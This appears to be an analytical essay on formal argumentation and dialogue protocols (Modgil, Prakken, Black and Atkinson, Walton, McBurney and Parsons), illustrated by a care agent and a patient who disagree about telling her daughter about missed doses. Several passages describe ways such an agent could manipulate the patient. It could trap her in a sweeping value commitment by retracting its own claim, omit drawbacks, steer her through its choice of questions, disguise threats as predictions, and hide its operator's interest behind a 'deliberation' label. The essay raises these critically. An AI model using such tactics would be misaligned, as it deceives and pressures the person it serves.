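When the facts are settled and the rankings still give different answers, the parties can only argue about the rankings. *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Prakken, 2010) develops a way to do this in which arguments can attack attacks. The claim that health comes first targets the attack that *Don't tell* makes on *Tell*, not *Don't tell* itself. If the claim stands, that attack fails. The claim that privacy comes first targets the attack that *Tell* makes on *Don't tell*.

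Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate the idea with two weather forecasts in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*. The BBC predicts sunshine for London and CNN predicts rain. One speaker prefers the BBC's forecast because the BBC is more trustworthy. The other prefers CNN's because it is statistically more accurate, and adds that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. Because of that last argument, the preference for CNN prevails, and so does CNN's forecast.

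The same approach is harder to apply to values. The patient might argue that privacy comes first because she is competent and the medicines are hers. The agent might argue that health comes first because her doctor has asked to hear about every missed dose. Choosing between these reasons requires ranking a patient's right to decide against a doctor's advice, which is another disagreement about values. An argument for either ranking needs its own reasons, which the other side can also challenge. Modgil and Bench-Capon place the original arguments on one level, preferences between values on a second and whole audiences on a third, and mention a fourth for arguing about which audience to prefer.

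Modgil and Prakken keep the regress finite by assuming a fixed number of levels. An argument can attack an attack only if that attack is on the level immediately below its own, and nothing can attack the attacks on the top level. They prove that, under certain conditions on the logic, the accepted conclusions do not contradict each other. This guarantee is valuable to a programmer, but it doesn't ensure a decision. If two opposed preferences are both on the top level, each remains defensible and the disagreement is unresolved.

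Moving up a level helps when the parties agree more about how to decide than about what to decide. The weather argument ends because both speakers presumably respect statistics. The patient and the agent may likewise both accept that a competent adult decides who hears about her medicines, even though they rank health and privacy differently. If they don't agree at any level, somebody has to choose the rule at the top. That has the same effect as fixing the ranking in the logic, except that the patient can see the rule and object to it.

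### Several values, and how much of each

Real arguments rarely promote just one value. Telling the daughter might protect the patient's health, give the daughter peace of mind and spare everyone a nurse's visit. Atkinson and colleagues have the speaker make a separate argument for each value. This keeps the record clear, but it means the values can't be combined. If the patient ranks privacy above each of the other values, her objection defeats each argument in turn, even if she would have given way to all three values together.

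Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let one argument promote several values. In their system, "health is preferred to privacy" compares all the arguments that promote health with all those that promote privacy. An algorithm then works out the most likely ranking of the individual arguments. This ranking is inferred from incomplete information, so recording it as something the patient said would be a mistake. For legal cases, Prakken, Wyner and Atkinson write argument schemes for comparing sets of values, with variants that allow for how far each value is promoted. The comparison is then a step in the argument, and the other side can challenge it like any other step.

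The more serious problem is that a strict ranking ignores degree, and few people hold values that way. If health ranks first, the slightest benefit to health outweighs any loss of privacy, so a missed vitamin pill would justify a call to the daughter just as a missed heart tablet would.

Weights would fix this. Suppose the patient gives health a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 2, and that telling her daughter reduces her privacy by 4 units but improves her health by 1 unit in the case of the vitamin and 8 in the case of the heart tablet. The weighted loss of privacy is 8 in both cases, while the weighted gain in health is 3 for the vitamin and 24 for the heart tablet, so the agent should tell her daughter only about the heart tablet. A strict ranking of the two values cannot give both answers. *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated...* uses value profiles of this general kind, which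 state what matters to an agent and to what degree. But the numbers in the example are invented, and it is hard to see how a patient would arrive at better ones. An agent that estimated them for her would have a lot of influence over the result, and its estimate would be harder to challenge because the numbers would look more precise than they were.

Degrees also matter when both arguments appeal to the same value. The patient might say that a fuss with her daughter would raise her blood pressure, which is an argument from health. Under Bench-Capon's definition, an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. Modgil and Bench-Capon suggest that the attacked argument should survive if it promotes the value to a greater degree, but they leave the details to future work.

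Some evidence suggests that value rankings can describe how people choose. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But in experiments, offers average about 40 per cent, and about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled the game with values such as equality, generosity and contentment as well as money. With value profiles for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life, their model very closely matched the offers and rejections observed in 15 small-scale societies. But those results had been public for years when they built the model, so the match is weak evidence that it could predict the behaviour of a new group, let alone of one patient.

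A protocol can also rank one value below another and still take the lower one into account. In the speed-camera example, the argument that cameras intrude on privacy attacks the proposal to install them, but the proposal does not attack it back. If life ranks above freedom, the attack fails and both arguments stand. The government installs the cameras, and the intrusion is still recognised as a drawback. Atkinson and Bench-Capon prefer this to treating the privacy argument as defeated, because it gives the government a reason to look for an option that avoids the intrusion. If there were money to educate drivers instead, they would choose that, even though privacy still ranks below life. In the home-care case, the modeller could let "telling her would intrude on your privacy" attack *Tell* without letting *Tell* attack it back. An agent that put health first would then still have a reason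 to try an evening reminder before calling the daughter.

### Values that a party cannot compare

Some people can't rank health against privacy at all. Kaci and van der Torre define two options as equally good when each is at least as preferred as the other, and as incomparable when neither is. A small additional benefit to health ought to persuade the patient if she holds the two values exactly equal, but it may make no difference if she finds them incomparable.

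Bench-Capon's framework does not distinguish between values she considers equal, values she considers incomparable, and values she has never thought about. In all three cases, *Tell* and *Don't tell* are each defensible for her. This accurately represents her position, but if a program requires a complete ranking, she might pick an order just so the conversation can continue.

The factual solution still works for her. If *Log wrong* stands, it defeats *Tell*, and she should accept *Don't tell* without comparing health and privacy.

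However, an audience that cannot rank the values may reject an argument that is acceptable under every ranking. In the case of Hal and Carla, every attack succeeds for an audience that cannot rank life against property. Poverty defeats Compensation, so Ownership survives and defeats Necessity. This audience must conclude that Hal may not take the insulin, although the audience that puts life first and the audience that puts property first both conclude that he may. A protocol should therefore check that everyone can compare the values before it reports such an argument as acceptable to everyone.

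### Rankings that change

Even a patient with a clear ranking of values may apply it only in certain circumstances. She might put health first for her heart tablets and privacy first for her sleeping pills. *On Structured Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Dung, Thang and Son, 2019) studies frameworks in which preferences depend on conditions. A care agent using this approach would store "health first, for heart medicines" instead of "health first". Without the condition, the agent could cite her decision about one medicine against her in a dispute about another.

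Rankings also change over time, and courts provide documented examples. In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young, a fisherman, had almost closed his net around a shoal when a rival slipped through the gap and took the fish. The court found for the rival, partly because it did not think judges should decide what counts as unfair competition. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show that the same arguments would favour Young if a court cared more about protecting economic activity than about the limits of its own role. They add that attitudes to regulating competition swing back and forth, so a future court might well decide that way. Their analysis explains a known decision, which is easier than predicting a new one. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) presents computational argumentation as the best basis for explaining legal decisions by AI, but still lists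 empirical validation in judicial settings as an open challenge.

A person may also have no ranking until the conversation leads her to form one. Atkinson and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle's observation that preferences are more often a result of practical reasoning than an input to it. The patient may discover how much she minds about her privacy only when the agent proposes to call her daughter. In that case, any ranking she gave at the start of the protocol would have been a guess.

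Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a dialogue game in which rankings of values emerge as the parties argue. Preferences are ordinary arguments in this game, so a party can put one forward, defend it or retract it. In their example, one argument from life and two from property form a cycle in which each attacks the next. The argument from life is objectively acceptable, but in earlier games its proponent could defend it only by committing to a ranking. In the new game, the proponent first claims that life comes before property, and the opponent answers that property comes before life. The proponent then retracts the claim and defends the argument from life with one of the arguments from property. Because the opponent has just ranked property first, it can no longer defeat that defence with an argument from life. The proponent wins without being committed to any ranking, though the opponent is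 still committed to putting property first.

Modgil and Bench-Capon present this as an advantage, which it is for the proponent. They note that claiming a preference first was tactically useful because it forced the opponent to assert the opposite one. A care agent could use the same tactic on the patient by announcing that health always comes before privacy, waiting for her to say that privacy always comes before health, then withdrawing its own claim and building its case on hers. Her commitment store would then contain a sweeping statement about her values that she made only to resist a claim the agent no longer defends.

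## How do deliberation, inquiry and negotiation settle a disagreement differently?

A care agent has a motive to trap the patient in a sweeping statement about privacy only if it is trying to defeat her argument. In deliberation it would be trying to agree on a plan with her, in inquiry to find something out, and in negotiation to strike a deal. These dialogues also end differently.

| Type | Main moves | The dialogue ends when | What counts as a settlement |
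|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Propose an action, assess it, state a preference, put it to a decision | Everyone confirms the same action, or fewer than two participants remain | A joint decision |
| Inquiry | Open a question, assert an argument, close | Both parties, one after the other, have nothing to add | A finding based on what the parties know between them |
| Negotiation | Request, offer, accept, reject, withdraw | One party accepts or withdraws | A deal that both accept |

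None of these settlements requires the patient or the agent to change how they rank health and privacy.

### Deliberation in eight stages

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons proposed the first general protocol for deliberation in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (2001) and published a fuller version in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (2007). A deliberation starts with a governing question, such as "What should we do about missed doses?", and nobody is yet committed to an answer.

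Many conversations that look like deliberation fail this test. Hitchcock and colleagues give the example of TRAINS, a computer assistant for scheduling rail freight. Its designers assumed that the machine and the user would each arrive with a plan and present it to the other, which makes the conversation closer to two-way persuasion. A care agent that opens with "I should tell your daughter" is also persuading, even if its designers call the conversation deliberation.

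The protocol has eight stages:

| Stage | What the participants do | Home-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise the governing question | What should we do about missed doses? |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, facts, and the perspectives from which to judge proposals | The agent names health as a perspective, and the patient names privacy |
| Propose | Suggest actions | Tell the daughter, or do nothing |
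| Consider | Assess the proposals from each perspective | Telling her is good for health and bad for privacy |
| Revise | Change the proposals, the goals or the question itself | Try an evening reminder first |
| Recommend | Ask everyone whether they accept one of the actions | The agent asks for a decision on the reminder |
| Confirm | Accept the action a second time | Both confirm |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | Both leave |

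Participants can move back and forth between the stages, with a few restrictions. They must discuss the question before proposing anything, and they can confirm only an action that somebody has recommended. Once everyone has confirmed an action, the dialogue must close, and anyone who wants to reopen the question must start a new dialogue. Only the first and last stages are compulsory, so a deliberation can end properly without a decision.

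The Revise stage is based on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp's idea that an objection can be a reason to modify a proposal. For instance, someone might object that malicious relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia. The drafters could then require the patient to be of sound mind and to consent in advance. In Hitchcock and colleagues' worked example, three participants discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. One proposes banning their sale, another objects that a ban would be expensive, and the first suggests limiting their use instead.

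The commitment rules make it safer to try out ideas, because proposing an action adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store, while asserting it does. The patient could therefore suggest telling her daughter about some medicines without the agent holding her to it later. A participant can state a preference between two actions only after someone has assessed both from some perspective. Others can then dispute the assessments behind the preference.

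A decision needs everyone's explicit agreement, so participants who disagree can block it at the Recommend stage by saying nothing. Mackenzie's rule instead treats silence as consent, which is much less safe for a tired patient.

Requiring unanimity has a drawback when there are only two participants, because each has a veto and the existing arrangement continues until they agree. If the agent notifies the family by default, the patient can't stop it without the agent's consent. Walton, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue* that doing nothing can be a course of action with significant consequences. They think deliberation has no burden of proof comparable to the one in persuasion, though they add that nobody had yet studied the matter. In practice the default has a similar effect, since it determines which party has to win the other's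 agreement.

The eight stages also leave out the central problem in a dispute about values. Participants can list health and privacy as perspectives and assess each proposal from both, but the 2001 protocol gives them no way to argue about how much each one matters. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree strongly about this and leave it for future work.

Deliberation can sometimes avoid ranking the competing values by finding another option. Walton and colleagues describe a town hall meeting about no-fault car insurance, where supporters say it would make premiums affordable and opponents say good drivers would unfairly pay for bad ones. If more competition between insurers would also lower premiums, the participants can choose that option without deciding whether affordability matters more than fairness. But a good argument against relying on competition could mean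 they have to decide after all.

Deliberation also requires openness. Hitchcock and colleagues would classify a discussion as negotiation if the participants are unwilling to share their information or preferences. By that standard, an agent that conceals its operator's interest in reducing call-outs is not deliberating with the patient, even if it completes all eight stages.

### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

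The eight-stage protocol leaves each participant to work out whether a proposal is acceptable. *Agreeing what to do* (Black and Atkinson, 2010) adds a method for doing so. Its system has four moves: open, assert, agree and close. To assert an argument, an agent names an action, the shared goal it would achieve, and a value it would promote or demote.

Each agent privately combines its own arguments with those the other has asserted, and evaluates them using its own ranking of values. An action is "agreeable" to an agent if at least one argument for it survives. The agent then chooses its move as follows:

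1. If the other agent has proposed an action that it finds agreeable, it agrees.
2. Otherwise, it argues for an action that it does find agreeable.
3. If it has no such argument left, it objects to a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
4. If it has no objection left either, it moves to close.

The dialogue succeeds when the two agents agree to the same action one after the other, and fails when they both move to close.

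In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents want to have dinner together. One cares most about the distance to the restaurant and the other about the cost. The second agent proposes a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first prefers an Italian restaurant because it is close by, but proposes it by saying that it is cheap. They agree on the Italian restaurant, and neither has to reveal its ranking of values. The care agent could likewise accept an evening reminder because it protects the patient's health, while the patient accepts it because it keeps her daughter out of the matter.

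Black and Atkinson show that every such dialogue ends, and that any action the agents choose is agreeable to both. If any action is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, the agents will have agreed on one. But what each agent finds agreeable depends on the arguments it has heard, so the guarantee has two gaps.

Suppose the patient and the agent are discussing whether to move one of her tablets from the morning to bedtime. Their rankings and arguments are as follows:

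| | Ranking of values | Arguments about the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Independence, comfort, convenience, health | It would be convenient; she would miss fewer doses (health) |
| Agent | Health, comfort, convenience, independence | She would no longer need a carer's morning visit (independence); the tablet would disturb her sleep (against, from comfort) |

If the patient argues from convenience, the agent is not persuaded, because it ranks comfort higher. It replies that the tablet would disturb her sleep. She also ranks comfort above both of her reasons, so she no longer wants the change, and the dialogue ends without agreement. But the agent knew about the carer's visit, which would have persuaded her, and she had an argument from health that would have persuaded the agent. Black and Atkinson use an abstract example of the same form to show that agents can miss an agreement that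 their combined arguments would support.

If she argues from health instead, the agent agrees immediately and so does she, but she never learns that the tablet would disturb her sleep. Under the rules above, an agent objects only to actions it does not find agreeable, so it never mentions the known drawbacks of a proposal it likes. The omission does no harm here, because the carer's visit would have outweighed the lost sleep for her. Without the visit, she would have agreed to something she would have rejected had she known what the agent knew. Black and Atkinson assume that agents do not mislead each other, but this omission follows from the strategy they define.

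They suggest that each agent build a model of the other's values and choose its arguments accordingly, so that agreements aren't missed. An agent that noticed how often the patient mentions independence would have brought up the carer's visit. The model would also help an agent choose whichever reason was most likely to get her consent.

Sometimes the parties can't agree, whichever arguments they choose. If the agent's only argument is that telling the daughter protects health, and the patient's only argument is that keeping quiet protects privacy, neither will find the other's proposal agreeable. Black and Atkinson suggest that the parties then hold a separate dialogue to compromise on their rankings. If both have the same value in second place, for example, each might agree to move it to first. This could produce a decision, but the patient's new ranking would present a concession as if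 it were what she values. An agent that stored this ranking might apply it to decisions she never had in mind.

### Building an argument together

Inquiry is for questions that neither party can answer alone. Black and Hunter describe two kinds in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*. In an argument inquiry, two agents combine their beliefs to construct an argument. In a warrant inquiry, they also collect the counterarguments and work out whether the argument withstands them.

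For example, the agent may believe that if the pharmacy delivered a full packet and one tablet is now missing from it, then the patient took her dose. The agent has the delivery record but cannot see the packet. It opens an argument inquiry about this rule, which creates a "query store", a list of claims that the parties should try to support. Here the list contains both conditions and the conclusion. The agent asserts that the packet was full, and the patient counts the tablets and asserts that one is missing. Either can now build the argument that she took her dose, which neither could do before. If one of the conditions had depended on another rule, they could have opened a smaller inquiry about that rule.

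A warrant inquiry then tests the argument against counterarguments. For example, the patient may remember finding a tablet on the floor, which suggests that she dropped the missing one. Every belief has a preference level, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest belief. Black and Hunter imagine that in medicine the levels would depend on the source, so an established clinical guideline might outrank a small trial. A counterargument defeats its target if it is at least as strong as the part it attacks. The agents arrange the arguments in a tree, with each argument's defeaters below it, and work up from the bottom. An argument stands if none of its defeaters stands.

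The inquiry ends when both agents move to close, one after the other. If only one does, the other can still assert something, which may give the first more to say.

Black and Hunter prove that the agents reach the same result as a single reasoner who held both agents' beliefs. This is a stronger guarantee than Prakken's result for persuasion, which covers only what the parties have said publicly. An agent following Black and Hunter's strategy would have to introduce the maintenance file about the faulty dispenser, and the order of the moves would not affect the outcome. The guarantee depends on both parties following the strategy, and an agent could withhold the file without making an illegal move.

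Full disclosure may be hard on the patient too. Black and Hunter argue for using a dialogue instead of pooling all beliefs partly because the parties then reveal only what could be relevant to the question. But if a hospital told her to stop her tablets before a procedure she wants to keep private, that fact is relevant. In a persuasion dialogue she could keep quiet and lose the argument, whereas the inquiry strategy would have her disclose it.

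Inquiry works best on the factual parts of the dispute, such as whether she took the tablet or whether telling her daughter would help. The preference levels rank beliefs by their reliability and both agents use the same ones, so inquiry cannot represent two people with different values. In related work, Black and Atkinson discuss a system that applies one shared ranking of values to everyone's arguments. They call its dialogues "joint inference" and distinguish them from deliberation, where the best outcome depends on whose point of view one takes.

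*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents an inquiry game for medical experts and reports a user test of a prototype. In the paper's invented example, three specialists disagree about whether a patient has depression or an underactive thyroid. Two propose closing the discussion without answering the third's suggestion of an extra hormone test. The third refuses, a colleague explains why the test is unnecessary for now, and all three then agree to close. Requiring unanimous agreement to close can stop a majority from ignoring a suggestion.

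The game also separates two meanings of "why". A speaker uses one move to ask for an explanation of something they accept, and another to ask for a justification of something they do not accept. A patient who asks "Why is this tablet so important?" may just be curious, but her question would count as an attack in Prakken's protocol.

### The case for inquiry in value alignment

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that researchers should focus on inquiry instead of persuasion. An AI system that makes decisions for people has to keep learning what they value, and it can do this by reasoning with them. Persuasion protocols suit this badly because they treat the conversation as a contest. In an inquiry, the person and the AI can build an argument together, and each can criticise their own arguments. The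 formal guarantees require participants to be honest and to say everything relevant, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think this is more reasonable to expect in a joint search.

In the first example, a travel assistant offers a user a week at a beach resort in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami, and the assistant asks why. The user replies that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. The assistant then plans the trip to Miami. In formal terms, the arguments for the two resorts attack each other, and the argument about labour practices defeats the one for Dubai. Ideally, the assistant would remember this concern when planning later trips.

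Choosing a holiday is a deliberation by Walton and Krabbe's definitions, because the question is what to do. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use "inquiry" more broadly, for any joint reasoning that supports a decision. The difference matters because Black and Hunter's guarantee applies to questions that pooled beliefs can answer, but a choice of holiday may depend on what the user values.

In the second example, a user talking with a "Socratic" language model proposes making abortion illegal. In answer to the model's questions, the user argues that abortion ends a life and that all humans have a right to life. The model then asks about a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, and the model asks why. When later asked for evidence about good and bad consequences, the model provides studies showing that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty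 in developing countries.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also describe a possible detour in which the model points out that a user's support for the death penalty contradicts a universal right to life. The user might then refine her principle to exclude people who have killed.

They list several requirements for such dialogues, most of which researchers had met only in part by 2024:

| Requirement | Why it matters | Progress by 2024 |
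|---|---|---|
| A strategy for choosing argument schemes and critical questions | Many are available at any point | Still open; they compare it to searching for moves in a game |
| A way to complete partial arguments | People often state only a conclusion | Suitable protocols existed, but did not cover arguments about preferences |
| Schemes and questions designed for ethics | General ones are too vague | They were developing a classification, using arguments from the debating site Kialo |
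| Schemes and questions for comparing preferences | A user may have to defend ranking one right above another | Part of the same unfinished classification |
| Proof that dialogues about preferences reach the right result | Otherwise the winning claim may not follow from what the parties said or believe | A protocol existed, but without the proof |
| Other moves, such as exposing a contradiction, that change beliefs | Socratic questioning relies on them | Theorists had partly formalised the moves, but not the changes of belief |

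Arguments with unstated premises can cause misunderstandings even when everybody is honest. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues) addresses cases where the listener fills in a different premise from the one the speaker meant. If the patient says only "It's private", the agent may assume that nobody should know about the missed dose, but she may mean that her nurse can know and her daughter can't.

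### Can a questioner avoid persuading?

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that the AI's role is to explore the possible ethical positions, not to persuade the user to adopt one. It is doubtful whether an AI that chooses the questions can explore positions without persuading the user, and the Socratic example shows some of the difficulties.

When the user says that the right to life comes first and the model asks why, her claim no longer counts as established until she gives a reason. The model doesn't have to defend the opposite ranking or even say whether it holds one. In most protocols, a question adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store, so a party that mainly asks questions can press its opponent to justify claims while committing itself to very little.

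The model's questions also put pressure on the user's position, since it raises the right to choose and might bring up the death penalty. The studies it supplies point the same way, although the request covered both good and bad consequences. The dialogue is invented, so it is not evidence of how a real system would behave. But it suggests that such a slant is easy to overlook, because it appears in an example meant to illustrate exploration without persuasion.

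If an inquiry stops before both parties have said everything relevant, whoever chose the questions has largely determined which considerations came up. An exhaustive inquiry would avoid this in theory, but no conversation about abortion covers every relevant consideration, and neither would a patient's conversation about a missed tablet. The care agent might ask "Would you want your daughter to find out only after you had collapsed?" or "Would you want someone reporting on you to your family?" Both are reasonable critical questions, but they invite different answers. An agent that learns the patient's values from her answer may then apply them to many later decisions.

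A developer could test whether a program steers people by running it with simulated users who start from opposite positions. The program should treat a user who puts the right to choose first the same way as a user who doesn't, asking her to justify that ranking and looking equally hard for contradictions in what she says. Failing the test would be good evidence of steering, though passing would not rule out subtler influence through wording. The program could also show the user all the critical questions that apply and let her choose among them. That would weaken the agent's control over the conversation, though whoever wrote the list would still have some influence.

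### Offers backed by reasons

*Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) describes negotiation as bargaining over scarce resources, including time, services and money. In a basic bargaining protocol, the party that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, make a different offer or withdraw, and no party has to give a reason.

Bargaining without giving reasons works best when both parties know exactly what they want. But people may have no settled preferences about something new to them, or may want something because of a mistaken belief. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who values a brand of car because they wrongly believe it is safer than others. An argument might correct that belief, but exchanging price offers will not.

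Giving a reason for a rejection can also save time. In another of their examples, a trade union rejects a pension plan and management responds with a different one, although the union's complaint was that the offer did not reduce working hours. A care agent could waste the patient's time in the same way by offering to wait for two missed doses, then three, then four, when she would happily let it tell a nurse after the first. Reasons can bring new issues into the negotiation too. A manager who cannot afford a pay rise might offer shorter hours once the employee explains why she deserves more.

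Amgoud, Parsons and Maudet (2000) say in *Arguments, Dialogue, and Negotiation* that early work on such systems was vague about how arguments fit into bargaining, and they propose a specific protocol to fill the gap. In *Modelling dialogues using argumentation*, Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons had adapted Mackenzie's game DC for several types of dialogue. McBurney and Parsons describe the negotiation protocol as an extension of this adaptation with extra moves. The parties can therefore bargain and argue within one set of rules.

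Rahwan and colleagues also include threats and promises of reward among the things negotiators exchange. A manager might offer a pay rise for finishing a project by a tight deadline, or threaten to fire people who miss it. Neither gives the employees any reason to think the deadline is sensible. If the care agent's operator also provides the patient's nursing visits, a threat to cancel them might well get her to accept the call to her daughter, but this would reveal little about what she values. A protocol could ban threats, but the agent might present one as a prediction: "Without family contact, we may not be able to continue the service." This would count as an ordinary claim under a rule based only on the type of move.

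### A deal about the missed doses

Suppose the agent acts for a clinic, and the clinic and the patient each score three policies from 0 to 10. If they reach no deal, the service ends, and both score that outcome as 0.

| Policy | Clinic's score | Patient's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter at once | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Tell her after three missed doses | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Never tell her | 1 | 10 | 10 |

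The last column applies the mathematician John Nash's 1950 rule of choosing the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Multiplying the gains favours deals that leave neither party with very little. The units don't matter, because doubling all of the patient's scores would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

The middle policy wins easily, but neither party has changed its values. The clinic would still prefer to tell the daughter at once, and the patient would still prefer that her daughter never know. When the patient misses a third dose, she may object to the call as strongly as she does now, even though she agreed to it. An agent would be wrong to record the deal as evidence that she cares equally about health and privacy.

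The result also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the agent would then tell the daughter anyway, the clinic would get 10 without a deal and has no reason to accept 7. If the agent instead needs the patient's consent, she would get 10 without a deal and has no reason to compromise. The middle policy is attractive only because both sides would lose if the service ended. Whoever sets the default can therefore decide the outcome before anyone makes an offer.

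Either party can also gain by exaggerating. If the patient reports scores of 0, 1 and 10 and the clinic is honest, the products are 0, 7 and 10, and the agent never tells her daughter. If the clinic reports 10, 1 and 0 and the patient is honest, the products are 20, 7 and 0, and the agent tells her daughter at once. If both exaggerate in this way, the products are 0, 1 and 0, and the middle policy again has the highest product. By her true scores, the patient does worse by being honest, getting 7 instead of 10 if the clinic is also honest and 2 instead of 7 if it exaggerates. She is even worse off if the agent estimates her scores for her.

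### Values that people refuse to trade

Scoring assumes that a large enough gain in one respect can make up for any loss in another. Walton and colleagues doubt that this holds in extreme situations, where some risks are too great to take for a small benefit. Psychologists have found that ordinary people also resist some trade-offs and may think it wrong even to consider them.

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues call a choice between a sacred value and money a "taboo trade-off". In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's life-saving transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants disapproved when he chose the money, but they also thought less of him if he saved the child after long reflection than if he did so quickly. When he had to choose between the lives of two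 children, they thought better of him for reflecting. The researchers call this a "tragic" trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another.

The home-care dispute contains both kinds of trade-off. The patient may find it painful but legitimate to weigh her privacy against her health. But she may be insulted if the clinic offers her a discount in return for permission to call her daughter, and a larger discount may insult her more. A single score for each policy doesn't show this difference, since the clinic's score of 10 could reflect the patient's safety, the clinic's costs or both.

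In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues found such a reaction in a real conflict. They presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding a material incentive increased opposition to the deal. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession on one of its own sacred values, even though the concession brought no material benefit. Acknowledging the patient's right to decide who hears about her medicines might likewise do more to settle the dispute than a better offer, although a dispute about tablets is very different from a war.

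Refusals to trade away a value are not always final. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner found that people who described a value as absolute often accepted exceptions after thinking about counterexamples. They were also more willing to compromise when the harm was small or unlikely. Some refusals may therefore be overstatements, and a negotiator may also claim that a value is sacred to get a better deal.

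The eight-stage deliberation protocol handles such refusals better than a table of scores does, because it lets a participant propose a constraint, which limits the actions under consideration. If the patient says "Never tell her without asking me first", the agent can record that as a constraint instead of giving the policy a low score that some large benefit might outweigh. The agent could still ask whether the constraint applies in an emergency, and the patient might well say that it doesn't.

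## When may a dialogue change type, and who decides if it fails?

A real conversation about the missed dose would probably move between several types of dialogue, and researchers call each such move a dialectical shift. Prakken notes that deliberation often turns into persuasion when the parties disagree about a plan's likely effects, and that negotiation does so when they disagree about whether an offer is in someone's interest.

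Many shifts are helpful. Walton's *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* describes a legislature debating whether to build a dam. Its members stop to question engineers and ecologists, then return to the decision better informed. Walton and Krabbe call this kind of shift an embedding, because the second dialogue serves the goal of the first.

They call a shift illicit if it blocks the first dialogue instead. In their example, a finance minister has to defend certain tax exemptions. He tells his critics that if they don't press for penalties, he won't oppose a bill that benefits them. The critics may find this offer attractive, but it gives them no reason to think the exemptions were justified. In *Knowing when to bargain*, Wells and Reed explain that this "fallacy of bargaining" depends on the shift being concealed or inappropriate. If both sides have run out of arguments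 and openly agree to bargain, they commit no fallacy.

### Why an auditor needs the labels

The same sentence can be acceptable in one type of dialogue and improper in another. Unions and employers routinely threaten each other in negotiations. But in one of Walton's examples, a professor tells a student to stop arguing against free will or fail the course. The student may be wise to stop, but learns nothing about free will from the threat.

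According to Walton, such arguments support a different conclusion from the one in dispute. The professor's threat is a reason to stop making the claim, not a reason to think it false. Similarly, if the care agent says that further argument will delay the patient's next nursing visit, that is a reason to stop arguing, not a reason to tell her daughter.

This test is harder to apply in a dispute about an action, because consequences are then relevant. "If nobody knows you're missing doses, you could end up in hospital" is a proper argument for telling the daughter. In Walton's scheme, a speaker makes a threat when they are able to bring about the bad consequence and undertake to do so unless the listener complies. If the agent predicts that the patient may lose her nursing visits, an auditor should therefore find out who decides whether she keeps them.

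A dialogue's label also determines what a concession means. Walton (1993) points out in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a commitment in a negotiation is a sacrifice made in the hope of getting something back, not an assertion that anything is true.

A false label can also change who has to give reasons. Suppose the operator has instructed the agent to get a patient's consent for family contact, and the agent opens with "Let's work out together what to do." The patient will probably treat what it tells her as shared information, although the agent has selected it to support one side. In a persuasion dialogue, she would know that the agent had a claim to defend and could ask for its reasons.

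### What the parties can bargain over

Castro (2020) argues in *Negotiation as a disagreement management tool* that people can bargain over policies but not over judgements of fact or value. Two lawmakers who disagree about a carbon tax can trade votes. If they disagree about whether human activity causes global warming, no payment gives either a reason to change their mind. By this standard, the patient and the agent can negotiate about when to call her daughter, but not about whether the log is right or whether health matters more than privacy.

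Even a policy may be unsuitable for bargaining. Castro imagines two doctors who disagree during an operation about which of two drugs will save the patient. It would be absurd for one to offer the other lunch in exchange for agreeing, or to suggest half a dose of each. Castro argues that negotiators give up some of their concern for the right answer to reach agreement, and here the right answer matters too much. "Tell her after three missed doses" may be a sensible compromise for a vitamin, but not for a medicine where the second missed dose could be fatal.

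### Dialogues about the dialogue

If shifts need consent, the parties need a way to ask for it. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues*, provide one by dividing a conversation into three layers:

- **Topics** are the statements under discussion, such as "the log is right".
- **Dialogues** are the persuasion, negotiation and other dialogues that the parties hold about those topics.
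- **Control dialogues** are about other dialogues. The parties use them to propose, accept and end the dialogues in the middle layer.

Each dialogue G has its own legal moves, ordering rules, ending rules and commitment rules, which McBurney and Parsons write as (Θ, R, T, CF). A dialogue of type G about topic p begins only after a control dialogue, BEGIN(G(p)), in which everyone consents to it. Any participant may propose at any time to interrupt the current dialogue and return to the control layer. The patient could do this by asking, "Are we still deciding something, or are you trying to talk me into it?"

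The parties can hold dialogues one after another, repeat them, run two in parallel, or embed one in another. In McBurney and Parsons's notation, G[H|Φ] means that the parties interrupt dialogue G after the sequence of moves Φ, complete dialogue H, and then resume G where they left off.

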